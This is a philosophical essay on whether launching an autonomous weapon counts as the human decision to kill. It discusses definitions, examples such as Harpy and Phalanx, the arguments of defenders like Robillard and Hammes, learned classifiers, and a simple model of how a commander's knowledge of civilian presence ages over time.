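# Whether Delegating the Decision to Take Human Life to an AI System Can Be Morally Justified

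## Autonomous weapons, and what deciding to kill means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still switches it on and sends it somewhere for a purpose, but nobody looks at the truck or the man in its path and approves the attack between the launch and the strike. Armed forces have used weapons of roughly this sort since the Cold War. States have argued for more than a decade over whether to regulate them by treaty, in talks that now run to 2028, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

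The moral dispute is about what a person does when he launches an autonomous weapon. Defenders of these weapons hold that he has decided to kill and that the machine only carries out his decision. Critics reply that he has left the most important part of the decision open. Both sides use the word "decide" freely, though much of their disagreement depends on what it means.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

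On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus the nearest thing to an official definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Aurel Sari sets it out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari thinks this definition is looser than it looks. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different nodes may spot the target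 on different occasions, so the person who activates the network, like anyone else, cannot necessarily say in advance which combination of parts is the weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, focuses on what the user knows. An autonomous weapon strikes when sensor data match a "target profile", a stored description of the kind of thing to attack. As the ICRC explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC (2026) went further and wrote that the user "cannot determine in advance" who or what the weapon will strike. That claim is too strong for some uses. For example, a crew that sends a radar-seeking weapon over an island with only one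 radar knows what the weapon will hit.

Several weapons resemble autonomous ones but are not autonomous in this sense. A remotely piloted drone may fly itself to the battlefield, but an operator watches the camera feed, picks the target and orders the shot. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), reports the ICRC's view that software that only helps with navigation leaves the decision to attack with the operator. An autonomous weapon also does not need artificial intelligence, since a crude trigger can be enough.

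A homing missile is a harder case, because it steers itself after firing and perhaps nobody can call it back. But a person chooses its target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects a target after a person has activated it, as Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. The American torpedo Fido, which from May 1943 homed on the sound of German submarines, is "semi-autonomous" in the Pentagon's vocabulary.

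The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons blurs with a bomb such as the CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003. A person picks a group of armoured vehicles, and the bomb releases 40 submunitions over them. Each submunition selects a vehicle on its own, within an area of up to 15 acres. The Pentagon still counts this as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, doubts that the distinction will hold much longer. The UN experts kept a similar distinction. Their *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, already stated that a system still meets the definition even if a human operator sets the target parameters. In the United Nations transcript of the group's last session, the chair explained that this covers a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to engage. An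 instruction to attack eleven particular tanks differs from an instruction to attack any tanks, but the difference shrinks after an hour, because some of the eleven may have left and others may have arrived.

Finally, some systems only recommend targets. They sort through images and signals to find them, and a person accepts or rejects each one. The Pentagon told Bloomberg News, in a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that its AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Such a tool formally leaves the choice with a person, but how much of a choice that person really has depends on whether they have the time and information to reject a target.

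Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the standard version:

- A person is *in the loop* if he decides in real time on each use of force.
- He is *on the loop* if the weapon acts by itself while he stands by and can override it.
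- He is *out of the loop* if no operator takes part once the weapon is under way.

Patriot and Aegis, two American air-defence systems from the 1980s, have automatic modes that put their crews on the loop. The Pentagon envisages more systems of this kind in targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, with AI initiating actions while people monitor it.

Some weapons are hard to classify with these labels. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in its sector. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, although its commander can switch it off and so seems to be on the loop. The gun selects and engages targets by itself, far faster than he can monitor it. Writers also differ on the word "autonomous", which Leveringhaus reserves for weapons with nobody on the loop and Work applies to supervised weapons too. Work's usage fits the definition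 better, because if a person could have stopped an attack but did not, the weapon still selected and attacked its target without his intervention.

### One weapon, from design to strike

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then destroys the radar. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has given conflicting accounts of how it works. In its promotional material, the company describes a weapon that loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously over a wide area. In June 2015, however, it told Saxon by e-mail that a "man-in-the-loop" is always involved when its systems acquire targets, and that no current system has the loitering mode.

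The designers make the first decisions, perhaps years before anyone dies and without knowing anything about the war, the place or the people in it. They choose the sensor and compile the library of radar signals that count as targets. Work describes the same arrangement in American search weapons, which do not attack an object that matches nothing in the library. A wrong entry in the library can therefore kill people.

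Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom a force may use violence. Commanders and their lawyers might use them to permit attacks on enemy air-defence radars, perhaps with an exception for those beside hospitals. Other people decide whether to send a Harpy at all.

The officer who authorises the mission sets its area, duration and number of munitions, relying on intelligence about where the enemy keeps its radars and where civilians live. He does not choose which radar the weapon will hit, because he does not know which ones will be transmitting.

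Saxon observes that the last human decision, made when the crew launches the missile, is a decision to launch and not a judgement about a target. There may still be no attack, because the munition will find no target if every radar in the area stays silent.

Two hours later a radar comes on. The munition's receiver picks up the signal, and the software matches it to an entry in the library, which makes this radar the target rather than the one behind the next hill. Nobody has asked whether the crew is trying to surrender, or whether a family has parked next to the radar to wait out the fighting. The software could take account of such things only if the sensor registered them and the designers had provided for them. The library lists radars, but the strike kills the people around them, and much of what matters morally about those people was still unsettled minutes earlier.

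How much is left undecided depends heavily on how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. LOCAAS, another of Work's examples, was an American weapon for finding hidden missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

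### Two older cases

Phalanx is a gun that navies mount on ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. According to the US Navy, in a description that Saxon quotes, it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. By function it is as autonomous as anything in the Harpy brochure, and yet it makes few people uneasy. The area is the air around one ship. An attack lasts seconds or minutes. What flies straight at a warship at high speed is most likely a missile with nobody aboard, so the main thing that activation leaves open is which missile the gun will fire at first. (An aircraft with a crew, or passengers, is another matter.)

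A landmine is simpler still. The person who lays it chooses a place and a trigger weight, but usually no end date, so it can kill a soldier or a child years later. The arrangement is recognisably the same, because someone set a condition in advance and was elsewhere when it was met. Diplomats do deal with mines under separate rules, however, and many people would hesitate to say that a pressure plate selects targets.

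Like a landmine, CAPTOR, an American sea mine of 1979, attacked without a human approving each attack. It was anchored in deep water and used sonar and software to detect hostile submarines, at which it released a torpedo. It did not respond to surface ships. Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. If the landmine is morally worse, as is hard to deny, the absence of a person at the moment of attack cannot be the whole reason.

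### Deciding, carrying out, delegating

To decide is to settle an open question, such as whether to attack or whom to attack. To carry out a decision is to do what someone has already decided, with no such question left to settle. To delegate a decision is to leave such a question for another agent or a system to settle. A woman who asks her brother to buy the blue coat in the shop window has him carry out her decision. If she asks him to buy her a warm coat, she delegates the choice of coat to him.

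A machine cannot settle anything if settling requires understanding or a will, and *Warfare* holds that existing weapons are tools in the hands of operators, nothing like moral agents. Delegation in the sense just given requires less. Before the radar came on, it was open which radar the Harpy would strike, and then the output of a program settled it. A coin toss settles who kicks off in the same way, without understanding or a will. Whether this kind of settling is good enough when the question is who dies is a moral matter that should not be decided in advance by a definition.

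A decision to kill can also be general or particular. In a general decision, someone decides to attack whoever meets a description, without knowing who that will be. In a particular decision, someone decides to attack an identified person or object now. The two can combine in several ways.

An artillery officer who orders a barrage on a grid square makes a general decision, because the shells will hit whoever is there. No particular decision about whom to kill follows, and he has not delegated one. The shells land within a minute or so, and who dies depends on where people are standing.

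The landmine also involves a general decision, covering "whoever steps here", with no particular decision after it. It differs from the barrage in how long that decision stays in force. The man who lays a mine may know the path well on the day, but his decision still applies after the war ends, the soldiers leave and children start to use the path.

Suppose a captain sends a squad to clear a building of enemy fighters. He too makes a general decision. But in each room a soldier has to decide whether to shoot a particular man, who may be holding a rifle or a broom. The soldier can hold his fire for reasons the captain never considered. The captain has delegated these decisions to people who can see what is in front of them and think about it.

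In the last case, a man pays a hired killer to shoot the courier who carries the cash out of a certain bank on Friday. The client does not know who will be on shift, so his decision is general. The killer makes the particular decision to shoot this person when the courier comes through the door. Few people would dispute that the client decided on a killing even though he did not know the victim's name, or that the killer also made a decision, unlike a bullet, which only goes where someone sends it.

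An autonomous weapon combines two features that appear separately in these cases. As with the barrage and the mine, no person makes a particular decision after the general one. But the weapon also selects among possible targets after the order is given, as the squad and the killer do. In Leveringhaus's example, programmers restrict a weapon to enemy tanks but would find it hard to predict which tank it will attack, or when and where.

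Schematically, a human sets a firing rule *R*, an area *A* and a period *T*. For each object *x* that the sensors register in *A* during *T*, the machine takes the sensor reading *s(x)* and computes *R(s(x))*, which is either "fire" or "hold". At launch, then, the person has decided to attack every *x* in *A* during *T* for which *R(s(x))* is "fire". Proposals for regulation tend to address the same three terms. According to Al Bayan, the ICRC wants limits on the targets a weapon may attack, where it operates and how long it stays active. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* summarises, also includes restrictions on the type of target among the controls on a weapon's "parameters of use".

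The weak point is that *R* applies to sensor readings, while the person who launches the weapon cares about *L(x)*, that *x* is a legitimate target at that moment. He hopes the machine will fire only when *L(x)* is true, but he can only give it a rule about signals, shapes or heat. A military radar's signal may be a good proxy for *L*, but the outline of a man with something long in his hands is a poor one.

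The person who launches the weapon usually doesn't write *R* either. Engineers write it, or they train a system on examples, in which case nobody may have written the rule out. Leveringhaus adds that autonomous systems may go on learning from experience, which makes their behaviour less predictable than that of automated ones. The person who launches such a weapon has fixed the rule only by choosing which system to use.

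### What makes a target legitimate

The content of *L* comes from the law of war and from just war theory, the branch of ethics that asks when killing in war is permissible. The basic rule is distinction, which permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. Leveringhaus follows the political theorist Michael Walzer (*Just and Unjust Wars*, 1977) in holding that non-combatants have a moral claim not to be intentionally killed by the enemy, and that combatants have no such claim. A person's status can change quickly. A fighter who throws down his weapon and surrenders is protected at once, and Al Bayan reports the ICRC's view that recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context. A general decision made three hours earlier cannot be based on that gesture, though it might include a rule for responding to it.

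Proportionality is the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. It presupposes that some unintended civilian deaths are permissible, a claim philosophers usually defend with the doctrine of double effect. Applying the rule requires comparing expected harm with expected advantage, and both estimates can change after the launch. For example, a market may open next to the radar, or the enemy may retreat so that the radar no longer matters. A firing rule based only on *x* would miss such changes, so it would also have to account for everything around *x* and the purpose of the attack.

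Liability to be killed is a narrower moral idea. A person is liable if killing him would not wrong him because of something he does or has done, such as being responsible for an unjust threat to others. Walzer's line between combatants and non-combatants does not match liability exactly, so some theorists want to replace it. A conscript who defends his village against an unprovoked invasion is a combatant, and the law lets the invaders shoot at him, but it is far from clear that he has done anything that makes him liable. A sensor can detect a uniform or a rifle, but liability also depends on who started the war and why. That is a question for the people who launch the weapon, and better sensors would not help them answer it.

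### Objections to any machine, and objections to unreliable ones

Suppose that engineers built a machine whose firing rule matched *L* perfectly, and that it never malfunctioned or was hijacked. Leveringhaus reasons from a similar idealisation, though he does not expect anyone to build such a machine, because he finds it hard to see how one could ever make the qualitative judgement that a given individual is a combatant. The idealisation separates objections about risk from other objections. Worries about mistaken attacks, software faults and hackers matter in proportion to the risk, and they disappear once the machine is perfect. Other objections remain, such as that killing by machine offends the dignity of the person killed. Leveringhaus himself has also objected that when artificial agency replaces human agency at the point of attack, people can no longer revise a decision to kill.

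The two kinds of objection are easy to confuse. *Warfare* lists hacking, bias, software bugs and moral qualms about machines making life-and-death decisions in one sentence, as if they were all the same kind. Test results can, at least in principle, answer a complaint about bugs, but they have no bearing on the claim that a machine should not decide who dies, however well it does so.

The responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, is harder to classify. Leveringhaus groups it with the arguments that assume an idealised machine. But the gap is supposed to arise from behaviour that no programmer could foresee, and a machine that attacked only legitimate targets, with only proportionate harm to others, would cause no wrongful harm. As an argument about wrongful deaths, it therefore depends on the machine being unreliable. The more demanding claim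 that someone must be answerable for every killing in war, including the permissible ones, would still apply to an idealised machine.

An objection based on unreliability can also hold for a very long time. If Leveringhaus is right that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians, it is wrong to use them to target individual people, and we can show this without any premise about dignity. He draws that conclusion himself, and he expects armed forces to prefer targets that are easier to identify, such as tanks, missiles and submarines. By contrast, Work expects AI to reduce misidentification, but his examples are air defence and air combat, where the system has to recognise an aircraft or a missile rather than judge whether a person is a fighter.

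## The argument that the launch is the human decision

Defenders of autonomous weapons seldom claim that a machine is fit to decide who dies. Their usual claim is that the machine decides nothing, because a person made the decision to kill when he launched it. In steps, the launch argument goes like this:

1. Every engagement follows from a rule that people wrote and that a person activated.
2. The machine that applies the rule has no aims of its own.
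3. Something that only carries out a rule, without aims of its own, does not decide.
4. So the machine does not decide to kill.
5. So the decision to kill is human, and the launch completes it.

The last step assumes that somebody must have decided on each of these deaths, a premise that defenders rarely state. The fact that lightning doesn't decide to kill a golfer doesn't mean that a person did. An autonomous weapon differs from lightning because people built it to kill, but there may still be no one who decided on a particular death it causes.

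The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that people made all the decisions, with designers, commanders and crew each contributing, or that the officer who launched the weapon decided to kill the particular people it killed. The second claim is much harder to establish, and defenders sometimes argue for the first and then rely on the second.

### An agent or a tool

Michael Robillard, a philosopher and Iraq veteran, has defended a version of the argument since 2017. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he objects that critics' picture of an autonomous weapon is incoherent because they treat it as making genuine decisions but deny that it could be responsible for them. One of these critics is Robert Sparrow, whose *Killer Robots* (2007) asks who should be held responsible when such a weapon is involved in an atrocity.

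Robillard answers with a dilemma, which he restated in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025). If the weapon is a real agent that makes its own decisions, it bears responsibility for its choice of targets and has rights, or at least interests that people must take into account. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it. He thinks there is no third possibility, and that talk of "quasi-agents" making "quasi-decisions" only gives those people an excuse.

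Robillard sets a high bar for being an agent. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), a blog post drawn largely from the paper, he says an agent must be able to guide itself by moral and epistemic reasons (reasons about what is right and what is true), bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. Switching off a machine that met these conditions, or making it fight our wars, could be a serious wrong. He doubts that software will ever meet them. He regards an autonomous weapon as a kind of institution, a set of procedures that people have devised, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether the procedures are carried out by a computer or by workers in an office building.

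He develops this comparison in *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an essay for The New York Times. He imagines a group of people physically carrying out the same steps as the weapon's software. He then asks whether an army organised like that would be any less morally problematic than the killer robot, and whether we would want to ban it too.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the use of silicon. But a critic can accept the comparison and still object to the procedure the army follows. Suppose each soldier compares a sensor reading with a printed list, fires whenever they match, and may not hold fire for a reason that isn't on the list, such as a white flag. Most people would find that army appalling, and real armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders. The thought experiment shows that it doesn't matter whether soldiers or silicon carry out the procedure,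 but it leaves open whether the procedure is acceptable at all.

### Artillery crews and rules of engagement

Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, thinks real armies already work much like Robillard's imaginary one. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post on an effective altruism forum, he complains that philosophers picture a soldier who deliberates about the ethics of each killing. He writes that soldiers actually learn to fight as a mechanical procedure and memorise their rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm that determines when they can use deadly force. Infantry often fire at an enemy position to suppress it rather than aim at individuals.

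Bogosian's main example is an artillery bombardment. An officer in the field, or his artillery observer, requests fire on coordinates, relying on what he can see of the enemy and perhaps on intelligence from others. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates to avoid hitting civilians or friendly troops. If the centre approves, it relays the firing angle to the gun line, and the crews fire. Someone else set the permissions and procedures beforehand. No single person works out whether the killing is moral, and Bogosian concludes that the system as a whole is as impersonal as an automatic weapon. He adds that when innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander who had improper procedures in place.

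Bogosian is right that nobody in this chain does all the thinking, and critics who contrast the machine with a solitary, reflective soldier are idealising the soldier. However, in his description a person looks at the enemy position and other people check the coordinates before the guns fire. Together they decide to attack that particular position now. With a Harpy, nobody looks at the target or checks its coordinates once a radar has come on. A bombardment that a staff planned the night before, with no observer, would be closer to the Harpy case.

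Rules of engagement also differ from a firing rule because they permit a soldier to fire without requiring him to. Like the men clearing the building, he can hold back, whereas a weapon with a firing rule must fire whenever the rule's conditions are met. Bogosian could reply that frightened soldiers fire at most of what they may fire at, and that a weapon's programmers can make its rule stricter than the rules of engagement. Both points are fair, but they concern how many people die, and a stricter rule still contains only the exceptions that somebody thought of in advance.

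### Activation as the human judgement

In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, the military writer T. X. Hammes, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, stresses that a human operator must activate each autonomous weapon, and that people also design, build, program and position them. He classes even a landmine as a "human starts the loop" weapon, because a person set its conditions in advance. Yet he also writes in the same passage that mines kill people "without another human making that decision". The two statements are consistent only if a human decided that the mine should kill people but no human decided that it should kill the particular person who set it off.

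The United States made this argument officially in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the experts' group in Geneva. The paper argues that a projectile may "select" a target without humans delegating any decision to machines, because its programming and sensors carry out the intentions of the forces using it. It also describes machines as "not intervening moral agents". The hired killer is an intervening moral agent because he makes his own choice after the client gives the order and before the courier dies. In the American view, no such choice occurs between a launch and a strike.

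The United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), more than 70 states at the Geneva session of March 2026 supported a binding standard of human control or of "judgment and control", while the American delegation rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The United States had given a serious reason for this preference in 2018, when it pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike has control over the weapon but exercises little judgement. *Human Responsibility Retained* gives an example from Gaza, where operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system recommended. A planner who spends a morning on a launch may well exercise more judgement than those operators did, but he is judging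 the mission, whereas they were at least considering a particular person.

The United States denies that it delegates the decision to either homing missiles or weapons that search for any member of a programmed category. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) treats the two separately. One heading covers weapons that help an operator hit a specific target he has chosen, and another covers weapons that engage targets he "did not know of" at activation, such as a rocket that nobody has fired yet. For unknown targets, the paper concedes that the operator "would not expressly intend to strike a specific target". It claims only that the use can still be lawful, as with anti-tank mines, which nobody lays with a specific tank in mind. So even the United States does not claim that the person who launches such a weapon makes a particular decision,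 only that a general one is enough.

The law's rules on distinction and proportionality apply to attacks, and the United States notes in the same paper that merely activating a weapon might not count as an attack. If so, the attack begins later, when no person is doing anything, which fits awkwardly with the launch argument. Defenders can answer that people often decide on an act well before it takes effect, as a poacher does when he sets a snare. That seems right, but the poacher decides only to catch whatever walks into the snare, without choosing a particular animal.

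### Rules that nobody wrote

The argument's first premise is that people write the rule the weapon applies. This is true of Harpy and its library of radar signals. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers note in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (2018) that software of this type generally recognises large objects such as tanks, airbases and missile batteries.

To build a learned classifier, engineers collect thousands of images that people have labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and a training program adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs agree with the labels. Given a new image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1, and the weapon fires if the score is above some threshold, say 0.95. People chose the images, the labels and the threshold, but not which features of an image raise the score, and it may be impossible to tell from the weights which ones do. The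 score may depend on the shape of a turret, or on tracks in the mud, which bulldozers also leave.

In a comment below Robillard's blog post, a reader similarly objected that when people program a weapon to learn, and then to fire according to what it has learned, the connection between what they did and whom it shoots becomes very weak. Robillard answers worries about learning with his dilemma. He concedes that something about learning algorithms might make a machine's decisions truly its own, but says the machine would then be a genuine agent. This doesn't meet the objection, because a learned rule can be one that neither the engineers nor the machine intended, as when the score depends on mud.

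A better answer for defenders is that a person can adopt a rule without being able to state it. A hospital that buys a blood test adopts a rule for whom to treat, and its doctors need not understand the chemistry if trials have established how often the test is wrong. The United States takes this view of automated target assessments. It holds that whether relying on one is reasonable depends on how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, what other information is available, and how urgent the decision is. It also admitted in 2018 that operators often could not understand how AI systems of the time worked, and cited a Pentagon research programme to make such systems explainable.

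The blood test comparison works as long as the patients resemble those in the trials. A commander who knows that a classifier made few errors on desert roads has adopted a rule for desert roads. If he launches it over a ploughed valley in spring, he has little idea what rule he is using. Ganascia and colleagues also ask how a machine could learn to tell child soldiers from children playing war if people can't tell them apart in the same photographs. This is too strong as a general claim about machine learning, since software can pick up regularities that people miss. But someone has to label the training images correctly, and for many questions about people nobody can do that from a photograph.

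The gap between what the person launching a weapon wants and what its software computes also makes it unclear what he has decided. Suppose an officer launches a weapon against tanks and it destroys a bulldozer. If he decided to attack whatever the software classified as a tank, he decided to attack the bulldozer, and with a learned classifier he could not have said what he was deciding to attack. If he decided to attack tanks, the attack on the bulldozer was not his decision. The United States takes the second view. Its policy calls force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target an "unintended engagement". That is the natural description, but it means that the decision to launch does not include a decision to make the mistaken attacks.

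Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, accepts much of what defenders say but still opposes the weapons. He agrees that the machine remains bound by its programming and is not a full agent, however complex its learning. Its operators therefore remain responsible, but they can neither control nor reasonably predict the machine's choice, which Bellaby considers a reason not to use it.

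### A machine without aims

Few critics claim that the machine has aims of its own. Ganascia and colleagues remark that nobody speaks of a "killer missile" when a missile kills someone, and they think that talk of "killer robots" wrongly suggests that the robot intends to kill. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), which defends the critics against the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that autonomy in a weapon is different from free will, and that one can object to autonomous weapons without believing that they have free will.

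The premise that the weapon has no aims of its own might be false for some future machine. Bellaby contrasts weapons that act autonomously within limits people have set with a fully autonomous machine, which could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. He expects such a machine would be too unpredictable to be of real use to an army. The premise is probably true of the weapons that armies have or are trying to build. But it does little to support the conclusion, because a roulette wheel has no aims either, and that does not mean the croupier decides where the ball lands.

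### Deciding on a kind and deciding on a person

Ganascia and colleagues describe the move from particular to general decisions in logical terms. For centuries, a soldier's target was whatever he aimed at before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the target becomes "an abstract symbol designated by a predefined rule". A joint statement by campaigners in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) draws a sharper contrast, describing the weapons as selecting targets on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human input". Defenders can fairly object to "rather than" because, at least where people wrote the rule, the processing applies criteria they supplied.

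They mainly reply that soldiers have always killed on general decisions. Besides the artillery barrage, they can point to the machine-gunner who suppresses a treeline without knowing whether anyone is in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to an article by Sparrow, makes this kind of argument. Sparrow had claimed that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to express respect for enemy combatants, and the response calls that distinction illusory.

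The reply shows that a general decision can be a decision to kill. But the client who hired the killer did not decide to kill Anna in particular, the courier who swapped shifts with a colleague that morning. If he learned that the courier was Anna, his sister, he might call off the killing. A person who makes a particular decision can respond to anything he learns about the individual, while a person who makes a general decision can respond only to what the description mentions and what he expects of the people who will fit it.

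For many military objects, a description is enough to identify a legitimate target. An enemy missile flying towards a ship is a legitimate target because of the kind of thing it is, and no further detail about it would change that. A description of people is seldom enough, because fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight can still match the description that made them targets.

In what Bellaby calls a personality strike, the weapon searches for one known individual, perhaps by facial recognition. The human operators have chosen that person, so the objection that a launch does not settle who is to die does not apply if the recognition works. But a launch can leave open more than the victim's identity. The operators have still not made a particular decision in the full sense, because they have not decided that he should be attacked *now*, when the camera has found him and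 he may be holding his daughter.

### Settling a question without deciding it

The argument has a premise that something does not decide if it only carries out a rule, and much depends on the word "only". Suppose a woman leaves her house to whichever of her cousins is the oldest when she dies. Her executor looks up the dates of birth and hands over the keys. He has found out something she could not have known, but he has not decided anything. If the will instead names "the most deserving" cousin, the executor has to judge, and the woman has delegated the choice to him.

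Now suppose the executor can't judge who deserves the house and gives it to the cousin who sent the most Christmas cards. He has applied a rule as mechanically as before. That cousin gets the house even though neither the executor nor the woman has answered the question she cared about, which was who deserved it.

A weapon that hunts radars is like the will about the oldest cousin, because the signal it detects is very nearly what makes the object a target. A weapon that attacks anyone whose outline includes something long and thin is like the will about Christmas cards. Defenders are right that this weapon makes no judgement, but it doesn't follow that a person has judged the man it attacks to be a fighter.

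Robillard's dilemma has the same gap. The weapon either is an agent or isn't, but if it isn't, it doesn't follow that some person decided what it did. A referee decides to toss a coin for the kickoff, but he doesn't decide which team kicks off. Robillard accepts that a weapon's output may not match what any of the people who contributed to it intended, and he attributes this to the blind spots of collective action in general. He may be right, but then people can together cause a death that none of them decided on.

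Robillard would reply that people remain answerable for building and using the system, as the referee is for using a coin. Wood (2024), in *Reply to “Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence”*, similarly holds that a human will almost always be responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. They may be right, but people can be answerable for leaving a question undecided, so their responsibility does not show that the question was decided at the launch.

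A defender's best reply is that the commander makes the judgement earlier. The United States insists that the commander must make the legal judgements about distinction and proportionality, and that the machine is not required to make them. On this account, the commander judges in advance that all or nearly all of the things that trigger the weapon in this area and during this period will be legitimate targets. He has then answered the question for all of them, much as the woman could have done if she knew that only her most deserving cousin ever sent cards. Whether he has really answered it depends on what he knows about the area and how long that knowledge stays true.

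### Knowledge that ages

Suppose a patrol has cleared an area and the commander knows at launch that it contains no civilians. Civilians then enter at random, on average 0.1 times an hour, or once every ten hours. If *t* hours are divided into *n* short intervals, the chance of an arrival in each is about 0.1*t*/*n*, so the chance that nobody arrives in any of them is about (1 − 0.1*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−0.1*t*), where exp is the exponential function. The table also shows a busier area, with one arrival an hour.

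| Time since the area was clear | Chance that nobody has come, at 0.1 arrivals an hour | Chance that nobody has come, at 1 arrival an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% |
| 6 hours | 55% | 0.2% |

Half an hour after the launch, the commander can be fairly confident that the area is still empty. After six hours he has little better than an even chance of being right, although he has made no mistake and the weapon is working properly. If he insists on 95% confidence, he can leave the weapon active for about half an hour in the quiet area and for three minutes in the busy one. The facts have little time to change when a shell lands a minute after the order, which is an important reason why the comparison with artillery makes loitering weapons seem easier to justify than they are.

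The size of the area matters as much as the time. If one square mile has 0.1 arrivals an hour, the 62 square miles that a LOCAAS could search would have 6.2. The chance that the area is still empty after half an hour would then be below 5%.

The model is crude because it assumes a constant rate and independent arrivals, whereas civilians flee together or come to market on the same morning. For the same average number of people, clustering makes it more likely that the area is still empty, but when it isn't, many people are present. The model also assumes that the area is certainly empty at the start. If the patrol was only 90% sure that it had found everyone, the chance that the area is empty starts at 90% and falls to about 49% after six hours. A civilian who is in the area may also come to no harm, because the weapon may never fire near him.

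Defenders can reply that a commander who knows the arrival rate can take it into account and judge at launch whether six hours of risk would be excessive. The United States describes proportionality this way, as an assessment of the risk of civilian casualties from activating the weapon. This answers the charge that the commander acted blindly, because he decided to accept a risk, as people in war do all the time. However, his decision was about the average risk over six hours, and a person watching in the fifth hour could have found out whether the farmer was there.

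American policy accepts that a launch decision can expire. In an example the United States gives, the parties negotiate a ceasefire after someone has authorised an attack. If the weapon then strikes the authorised target, the engagement may count as unintended because the facts have changed too much. The Pentagon therefore requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time that fits the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request more human input. The think tank CNAS (2016) likewise held that people need enough information about the weapon, the targets and the context, and must remain able to decide when engagements should stop, though it did not require real-time supervision.

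Another remedy is to add a camera and software that holds fire when people are near the radar. This might save lives, but it doesn't help the launch argument. The more such a weapon responds to what has happened since the launch, the more its software decides what the commander left open. On a long mission, unless a person checks again, either the commander's information becomes outdated or the machine takes over part of the assessment.

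### Launches that the argument covers

The argument works best when the weapon operates briefly, in a small area, against military objects that a sensor can reliably recognise. A ship's crew that switches on Phalanx as a missile approaches has made every decision that matters. The United States adds the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, where the area itself is the target, as it would be for artillery. Even Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged, though he still finds something ethically problematic about such targeting.

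The argument is harder to apply to a Harpy, a munition that searches for radars and attacks them, when it makes a long flight over a wide area. The commander's decision to attack radars reasonably includes the radar it hits. It much less clearly includes a decision to kill the people nearby, because the commander had to estimate before launch who would be there, and that estimate becomes less reliable the longer the Harpy flies.

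Hammes favors autonomous weapons but excludes missions to hunt individuals. For two decades, American drones carried out such missions over days or weeks, while analysts evaluated each one and senior officers made the final decision, usually after consulting lawyers. Hammes thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons under those conditions and still is. He defends them for battles with so many drones that nobody could assess each target. The case for a general decision to launch therefore rests on necessity. If the launch were the whole decision to kill, it would be hard to explain why a human decision on each target should be preferred whenever there is time for it.

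The argument is weakest for what Bellaby calls a signature strike by an autonomous drone. The drone would attack people whose pattern of behaviour resembles that of militants, without anyone knowing who they are. If the software has learned the pattern from examples, perhaps nobody can say what the pattern is. The drone might also search for days among people who come and go. The officer who launches it has decided that some men will die for behaving in a certain way, but he doesn't know which men, what exactly they will have done to match the pattern, or whether any of them will be a fighter.

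## Whether the person who launches is responsible for each death

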